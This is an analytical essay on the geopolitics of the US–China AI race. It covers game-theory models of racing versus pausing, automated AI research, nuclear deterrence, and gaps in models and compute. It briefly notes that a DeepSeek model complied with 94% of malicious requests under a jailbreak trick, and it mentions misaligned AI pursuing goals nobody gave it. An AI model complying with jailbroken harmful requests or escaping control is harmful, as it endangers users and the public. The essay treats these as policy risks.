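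Most game-theory models of the AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, competing teams choose how much to skimp on safety to move faster. Hostility between teams makes a disaster more likely in the model, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can too. Later researchers have asked when states would want to join such a race.

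Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that the race could be either kind of dilemma. The three work at RAND, where mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In their model, two countries each choose steady or accelerated development of AGI, and one of them is certain to build it. The country that builds it first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which covers misuse and war as well as loss of control. If only one accelerates, the steadier country has a chance x, below 50%, of finishing first anyway. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

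(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating when the other does not, before counting the shared cost. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. The gain is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, and one country's payoffs are:

| | Other is steady, c = 10 | Other accelerates, c = 10 | Other is steady, c = 30 | Other accelerates, c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | 60 | 34 | 60 | 14 |
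| **Accelerated** | 66 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

When the shared loss is 10, accelerating is better whatever the other country does. When it is 30, accelerating is better only if the other country accelerates too, so the race is a trust dilemma. Holding back is then better if the chance that the other country will also hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared loss. With a gain of 16, that threshold is 53% when the shared loss is 30, and it would be 10% if the loss were 160.

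In this model, a country that knows the other will accelerate should always accelerate too, however large the shared harm. This is because the model assumes that one country's acceleration exposes both to the full danger, and that a second country accelerating adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries might choose differently if two accelerated programmes were more dangerous than one. The model also assumes that AGI does no catastrophic harm if both countries develop it steadily, which favours restraint.

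In another version, the countries play repeated rounds, earning ordinary returns from AI until one of them builds AGI. These returns can sustain restraint even when the shared cost is too low to do so alone. In the example with a shared cost of 10, accelerating has a net gain of 6. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, steady development needs to earn only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone for restraint to be stable. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 6 more. An agreement would thus be easier to reach while AGI seemed distant. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly extends a model of the race to include cumulative risks such as misalignment and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

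In a blunter version of the dispute online, Hunter Ash, a commentator who describes himself as very far from the AI safety camp, argued that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it. If a rival built AGI in secret and kept control of it, a country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He thought mutual restraint could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

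*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, answers him with a simple model. If its rival is holding back, a state that builds will either win or lose control. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, building is a bad bet only when the chance of losing control is above 50%, much as Ash said. That threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing to the rival does not affect these thresholds, because a rival that is holding back cannot win. But it matters if the state doubts that the rival is holding back, which was Ash's main worry.

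One commenter objected that winning might be extraordinarily good, since a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing could be choosing between death and a very long life. That would raise the figures again.

### When one country is ahead

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one of them be ahead. In their model each state either races or pauses. Pausing means delaying to make the technology safe, and a state that pauses can still be the first to build superintelligence. What each state should do depends on four variables:

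- The capability gap is the size of the leader's head start, which determines its chance of winning if both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control falls on both states. Roussel and colleagues measure it against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1, and they let it be much higher than 1.
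- Technological uncertainty is their term for doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. Somebody always wins in their formulas, though, so in practice it measures how much luck matters compared with a head start.

They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, and that one that pauses and wins has none. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys. In the largest, which covered more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Typical estimates for extinction itself are around 5%.

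Suppose that two states are level, that the winner takes everything and that luck plays a small part (an uncertainty of 0.1). A state that races while its rival pauses increases its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good, the model gives one state these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
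| **State races** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to pause if the other will, but to race if it won't. This Trust outcome occurs when the cost of losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range, a state should race even if its rival pauses, so both race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above it, a state should pause even if its rival races, which leads to Safe Harmony.

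A fourth outcome, Subversion, arises only when one state is clearly ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain by taking risks. The follower races because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. The table compares a race between evenly matched rivals with one in which the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, keeping the other assumptions the same.

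| Cost of losing control | Level rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
| 3 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Leader pauses, follower races (Subversion) |
| 5 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. For evenly matched rivals, raising the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the harm from losing control at which both pause without needing trust from 8.9 to about 2.2, because racing then has less effect on who wins. A smaller prize for the winner also makes pausing more attractive. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the harm would have to reach 2.9, not 1.6, before a mutual pause became possible. The risk from racing also determines how much speed a racer gains, so the model cannot represent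 a race that is very fast but only slightly dangerous.

The assumption that most favors a moratorium is that pausing eliminates the risk completely. A real pause might end with researchers still unsure how to control superintelligence. Another simplification is that the contest ends when somebody wins, although the losing state might go on to build a dangerous system of its own. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Rendall and colleagues, so the two are not entirely independent.

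States act on the risks they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the government safety institutes that followed. But most of their political examples date from 2023 and 2024, before the second Trump administration. Rendall and colleagues say this administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates.

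### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the danger of misalignment. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that the United States needs a large lead so that it can use part of it for safety. It might, for example, pause development for six months during the intelligence explosion, or devote much of its computing power to alignment research. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could do this, while one with a two-month lead would have to keep going at full speed and hope nothing went wrong.

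He calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could be permanent, and would be tempted to break the treaty. He would rather see the United States gain a large enough lead to impose safety rules on everyone else, as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a more recent version of the argument. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, while a large lead would make it easier to engage China on safety.

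In the formula, a lead is useful if it lowers q for the leading country. Suppose that loss of control is 10 times as bad as domination, that there is a 20% chance China will build if the United States abstains, and that a Chinese project would have a 10% chance of losing control. Building is the better choice only if the extra safety work cuts the American risk from 10% to below about 4%. Nobody knows whether six months of work would do that. If there is a 90% chance that China will build, the United States should build even if its own risk stays at 10%, and any reduction in that risk adds to the benefit.

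The model by Roussel and colleagues also partly supports the argument. When the penalty for losing control was 5, a clear leader paused whatever its rival did, while evenly matched rivals needed to trust each other to pause. But when the penalty was 3, the follower used the leader's pause to race.

A lead in AI improves safety only if the country that has it is willing to use the extra time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner took this willingness for granted, although the Trump administration wants AI dominance and has shown little interest in alignment. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States built superintelligence, or that the United States could intimidate it into accepting American safety rules. Officials who believed that the AI race would decide the wider contest between the two countries would find it hard to stop when they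 were six months from winning it.

Katzke and Futerman make the related objection that a lead big enough to give the United States time for safety is also big enough to provoke a war. Chinese leaders may attack if they understand what superintelligence could do and see that they are losing. They have less reason to attack if they think they still have a good chance of winning, but then the race must be close and the United States has no such lead. Hawks could answer that nuclear weapons would deter China from attacking. Rendall and colleagues agree that it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, but they think either might take the risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way.

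The argument also supports some ways of gaining a lead better than others. A crash programme speeds up the leader, which leaves its own engineers less time to solve alignment. Chip controls, which Anthropic emphasises, slow the rival instead. Someone who wanted a lead purely for safety should prefer chip controls, and could support them while opposing a Manhattan Project for AI.

Some safety measures may hardly reduce the lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that specific safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If that is right, the United States can adopt testing rules without giving up much of its lead, whether or not China adopts them. The same may not be true of a long pause, and the essay notes that most people who want one want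 China to pause too.

### The danger of a careless rival

Hawks can also argue that holding back might make loss of control more likely, because a less careful country would build superintelligence instead. Let q′ be the rival's chance of losing control, which may now differ from q. The overall chance of losing control is q if the state builds first and r × q′ if it abstains. If q′ is at least q / r, building endangers humanity no more than abstaining and also protects the state from domination, so it is the better choice however large E is.

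If q is 10% and there is a 20% chance that the rival will build, the rival's risk would have to be at least 50%. If that chance is 90%, about 11% is enough, so the rival would need to be only slightly more careless. When r × q′ is smaller than q, abstaining is the better choice once E is large enough. For someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than domination, the decision depends only on which choice makes loss of control less likely.

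Anthropic presents evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers found that, when they used a common trick to get around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

These figures mostly concern misuse, however. A model that helps a criminal obeys its user, whereas a misaligned model pursues goals that nobody gave it. Poor safeguards against misuse may indicate a generally careless developer, but they do not show that q′ is higher than q. A Chinese laboratory that is careless with today's models could also become more careful as models grow more dangerous. American developers might take less care in a race, which would raise q.

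The argument also assumes that building first stops the rival. Suppose the United States has a 10% chance of losing control of an AI it builds (q), China has a 90% chance of building one if the United States abstains (r), and China has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI it builds (q′). If the United States abstains, the chance that somebody loses control is 0.9 × 15%, or 13.5%. If it builds and thereby prevents China from building, the chance is 10%. But if it builds and China then builds anyway, the chance is 23.5%, because the world faces both risks. To benefit from building first, the United States would have to be able and willing to shut down the Chinese project, by force if necessary, or have an AI that could contain a dangerous Chinese one.

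Rendall and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the rival's risk without racing. No country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so a country that solved part of the alignment problem would have good reason to share the solution with them. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing would reduce q′ even without a treaty between the two governments. Sharing would work only if the solution could be separated from secrets that made AI more powerful, and if the rival trusted it enough to use it.

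## Would falling behind in AI be irreversible?

The insurance argument for a hawkish tilt works only if falling behind in AI causes a loss that a country could never undo, but "falling behind" could mean three different things. It could mean a commercial lag, where a rival's companies sell better AI products and take the profits. It could mean a military disadvantage, where the rival could win some conflicts it would previously have lost or avoided. Or it could mean permanent domination, where the rival gains a decisive advantage and can impose its will for good.

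A country can recover from a commercial lag or a military disadvantage, though it may take years and a lot of money. Only permanent domination is irreversible by definition. Hawks therefore have to explain how a lead now usually measured in months could become permanent.

### How a small lead could grow

Followers in most industries can catch up because copying is easier than inventing. AI might be different because it can help build its own successors. A company that trains a better model can use it almost immediately to help develop the next one, whereas a better chip usually takes years to reach production.

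*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems matched expert researchers and were no more expensive to run than today's models, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI's total cognitive labour was growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. Once the two were similar in size, overall research effort would start to grow at closer to the AI rate, which they think would probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. To show how little time this would leave for decisions, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times faster, with the United States dropping the atomic bomb on Hiroshima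 three months after launching the Manhattan Project.

AI systems that are better at research do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries run out. Researchers summarize these two effects with a number, r, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the research makes an automated workforce about 2.8 times as productive. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as productive, the next doubling takes about 40% longer, and progress slows.

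Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range once AI did all the research, and there were no other constraints, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 18 months. But progress might well be slower, because training a leading model can take three months or more and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Experiments also need computing power, and if they need proportionally more of it as models grow, better software could not produce an explosion on its own. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

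### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, with METR's 95% confidence interval running from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

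In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose half of the company's progress normally comes from using more computing power for training and half from better software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in Cotra's simple model the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of their labour. Tripling that pace therefore takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for easy ideas running out sooner, she suggests the boost may be about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

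However, METR mainly compared Anthropic with its own past, and a lead grows only if the leader is speeding up more than its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. The drop might mean that Anthropic was pulling away, though METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work. Designing and using weapons would often be complex in this way.

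### Why a growing gap may still be temporary

Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and AI doubles the pace of progress every six months once a country reaches a certain point. (A tenfold increase in 18 months would be slightly faster.) The table shows each country's progress since the leader reached that point, measured in years at the original pace.

| Months | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
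|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 24 | 15 | 7 | 8 |

The follower stays six months behind, but after two years that gap equals eight years of progress at the old pace. That lead might be enough to win a war. But if the leader then ran out of discoveries, the follower would catch up within six months.

So faster research can produce an enormous gap without making it permanent. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to disarm the follower or shut down the follower's AI programme. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a decisive advantage requires both a sudden jump in capability and the ability to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

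### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country keeping enough weapons after a surprise attack to retaliate. Some analysts fear that AI could locate a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, letting an attacker destroy them all at once. It might also disable the systems that carry launch orders, or make missile defences good enough to stop any surviving missiles.

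The political scientist James Fearon doubts that falling behind in AI would be irreversible. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

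A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Nobody could rehearse this, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success when thousands of untested steps had to go right. The defender could make a strike harder by using decoys and isolating its command systems from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, the defender could move its missile submarines to a large lake. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

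Some of these countermeasures are frightening, and Fearon accepts that trying to restore deterrence could be dangerous and expensive. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers mass mind control fanciful. He objects to assuming that a hypothetical AI has whatever powers an argument requires. If an AI could do anything, he writes, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

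How quickly each side could act matters most. If superintelligence did decades of weapons research in a year, a rival relying on human engineers might not finish its countermeasures in time. Fearon replies that the attacker faces delays too, because a design is useless until factories have built the weapon and soldiers have learned to use it. The defender can also start early, since many of the countermeasures do not require advanced AI.

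Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried than Fearon. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they think that AI may make nuclear weapons much easier to find, and that deterrence might be undermined if a state merely believes a rival could find its weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. If so, a state with a sound deterrent might avoid domination but still end up in a war.

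Fearon's argument is also compatible with serious losses short of conquest. North Korea is safe from invasion, but few American officials would accept a similar position for the United States. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have much less protection.

### Theft, copying and diffusion

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any country could get far enough ahead in AI to dominate. They imagine numbering AI systems by capability. A level 30 system might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country at level 15 but not over one at level 29. If so, a country could lead in AI without being able to dominate the others.

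A follower can stay close by training its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, or by stealing the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which a company at level 5 could withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and they are unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months.

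Stealing the leader's AI model would not give a follower more chips to run it on. Suppose AI did all the research and the follower had a tenth of the leader's computing power. The follower could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments, so in Cotra's model it would progress at a tenth of the leader's speed. The theft would close the gap for a while, but the follower would then fall behind again unless it stole a newer model.

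The country that leads in AI also has to turn its AI into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies with many uses, which suggests that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, so a country with a slightly worse model but better factories might have the stronger military.

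Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard these points as conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the value of racing only modestly. In their illustrative payoffs, a state that races while its rival holds back now gets 3, down from 4, which is the same as it gets from mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state gets 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on their other arguments, that cooperation has further benefits and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

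### Could a rival sabotage the leader?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would try to stop a state that made a bid for dominance. They could secretly sabotage its AI projects, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Expecting this, each state would hold back from building superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

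Sabotage could erase a lead by stopping the leader temporarily. In the example of two countries six months apart, a six-month interruption would let the follower catch up, even when the gap equaled eight years of ordinary progress.

Critics doubt that sabotage would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

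Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage, even in wars involving countries skilled at them, and that AI could help companies repair their weaknesses. If hacking and covert sabotage failed, only missiles would be left. Destroying a data centre would also leave the leader's research ideas intact, and better algorithms could eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. They think deterrence could slow AI development but not halt it permanently.

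These are good reasons not to rely on sabotage as a lasting system of arms control. They are less reassuring to a leading state that hopes to dominate its rivals peacefully, because a rival that expected to lose its independence within months might attack even if it would probably fail. The possibility of sabotage therefore makes permanent domination somewhat less likely and war more likely.

### How much suspicion each loss justifies

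Falling behind commercially gives a country almost no reason to suspect its rival's intentions, because a peaceful competitor would take customers just as a hostile one would. It may be a good reason to invest in research or train more engineers, but those policies make sense whatever China's leaders want.

A military disadvantage justifies more suspicion, because it does serious harm only if the rival is willing to use force. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI helps to disable American forces early on. A Chinese takeover might be permanent for the Taiwanese, although the United States would survive and could rebuild its forces. Officials could reasonably guard against this even if they thought an attack was unlikely, for instance by making American missiles in the region harder to find. The danger would not by itself justify racing to superintelligence, especially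 since losing control of a superintelligence would also be irreversible.

Permanent domination could justify the most suspicion, but only if it is a realistic possibility. Suppose it would be 1,000 times as bad as guarding against a rival that turns out not to be hostile. How likely hostility must be to justify guarding then depends on the chance that trusting a hostile rival would lead to domination that guarding would have prevented.

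| Chance of domination if officials trust a hostile rival | Expected harm, relative to a false alarm | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 3% | 30 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |

Someone who agreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays might choose a figure near the top of this table, while someone persuaded by Fearon might choose one near the bottom. So two officials could agree about China's intentions and about how terrible domination would be, but disagree about whether to race.

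For a rival to gain an irreversible lead in AI, five things might all have to happen: AI research accelerates dramatically, the rival reaches that point first, its lead survives theft and sabotage, nuclear deterrence fails, and the rival uses its opportunity. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance would be about 3%. But a sufficiently fast acceleration would make several of the later steps more likely, so an official who expected one could reasonably give a much higher estimate.

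### Signs that a lead is compounding or eroding

Several observations would help to settle the disagreement.

| What to observe | Sign of a compounding lead | Sign of an eroding lead |
|---|---|---|
| Time the follower takes to match the leader's results | It grows | It shrinks |
| Pace of progress in each country | The leader's rises faster | The follower's rises faster |
| Returns to AI research (r) | They stay above 1 as AI does more of the work | They fall below 1 |
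| Theft and copying | The follower cannot reproduce new breakthroughs | It reproduces them within weeks |
| Military use | The leader can reliably track hidden nuclear forces | Decoys and other countermeasures keep working |

The time lag alone can be misleading. In the example of two countries six months apart, the lag stayed the same while the gap in capability grew sixteenfold. Officials would need to know how fast both countries were progressing as well as how many months separated them.

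Public releases are a poor guide to that speed. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. The sustained acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. Even Anthropic may have recognised the change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

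Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. American officials could use such reports to judge whether American progress was accelerating. To judge whether the country's lead was growing, they would also need to know how fast China's unreleased models were improving.

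## Have rivals been overestimated?

Outsiders can't assess China's unreleased models, but they can download and test many of the ones its companies publish. In late 2026 the best of these were a few months behind the best American models, even though China had far less computing power. Several Chinese companies openly wanted to build AGI, but there was little public sign that the government was racing to superintelligence. American officials who called China an equal, or said it was running a national crash programme, therefore went beyond the public evidence, though people have also underestimated China.

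### The gap in models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of benchmark tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

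This lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4.

Other tests give different results. The model scored 55 on another index when Moonshot began selling access to it in October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. By that measure Moonshot had almost caught up. But *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen, so an official who looked only at public tests would probably think China was closer than it was.

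The gap also depends on the skill. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open model in this area was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that two earlier Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

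A model that is six months behind can still do harm. In another test, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An official who was wrong about who was ahead could therefore still be right to worry about Chinese hacking.

All these figures leave out unreleased models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba keep some or all of their models closed. The best downloadable Chinese model may therefore not be the best one China has.

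### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

In August 2024, the largest site was a Google site in Nebraska about as big as Horinger is now, and the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. Horinger should grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling at the same rate, Horinger would then have about 3% of it.

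The 7% figure compares two sites, not two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, a national gap of about five to one. The gap may widen, because Huawei struggles to get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's (1 / (11 × 9)). Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%. But Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so Huawei's output is not their whole supply.

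Graylin credits better algorithms with keeping China only three months behind the United States despite its shortage of chips, and estimates that China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI while the United States spends more than $1 trillion. The House Homeland Security Committee credited copying from American models. The Chinese columnist She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) replies in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American companies had strengthened their defences against such copying. That counts against the claim that Chinese progress is only copying, although Moonshot could have collected the answers it needed before the defences improved.

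Which gap matters more depends on what an official fears. The three-month gap in models is a better guide to what Chinese hackers or companies can do now. The gap in computing power is a better guide to who would win a race to superintelligence, because automated researchers need chips to run on.

### How earlier claims about China fared

People have both overestimated and underestimated China's position, and some of the underestimates came from hawks. The table compares five claims with what followed. The first is from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays, and the second is from the security company Recorded Future (2025). The third is from an article in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, by Yu Xiaohui, who runs a Chinese research academy for communications technology (Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). The fourth is from analysts in the South China Morning Post (Shen (2026), in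 *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), and She Zongming reports the fifth. The scores in the first row are from SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*.

| Date | Claim | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | China's best models are comparable, at most, to those of second-tier American laboratories | In December, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a combined scale, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o | Soon too low |
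| May 2025 | Chinese models are three to six months behind, and the gap is shortening | The gap for open models averaged about three months in October 2025 and four in early 2026 | Right about the size, doubtful about the trend |
| May 2026 | Chinese companies often catch up within one or two model cycles, which now last weeks | Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July | Too high |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks" | The same 95 days | Too high, if the analysts meant a gap of weeks |
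| Autumn 2026 | Chinese models may be finished | Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November | Too low |

Some of these mistakes come from timing. The gap shrinks suddenly when a Chinese company releases a major model, then grows until the next one. Analysts who judge China just after a release will tend to think it is about to catch up, while those who judge it two months later may think it has stalled.

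Yu's claim shows that Chinese officials can exaggerate China's strength too. An American official who believed it would have raised a false alarm on Yu's word. By contrast, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders playing down expectations in January.

Forecasts about chips have held up better. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but might train on Chinese chips when they could not get Western ones. Graylin describes a food delivery company that trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on about 50,000 Huawei chips. This shows that a Chinese company can build a large model without Nvidia, though Chinese companies may still prefer Western chips.

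### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese official documents mostly describe AI as a way to improve the rest of the economy. Yu's article is typical. It promotes the government's "AI+" policy, which aims to spread AI through every industry, and calls for China to seize the "commanding heights" of industrial applications. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise found officials focused on domestic uses of AI that they could monitor and steer. The government uses such documents to give instructions, so they are good evidence of what officials and companies are supposed to work on, but a secret superintelligence programme would not appear in them.

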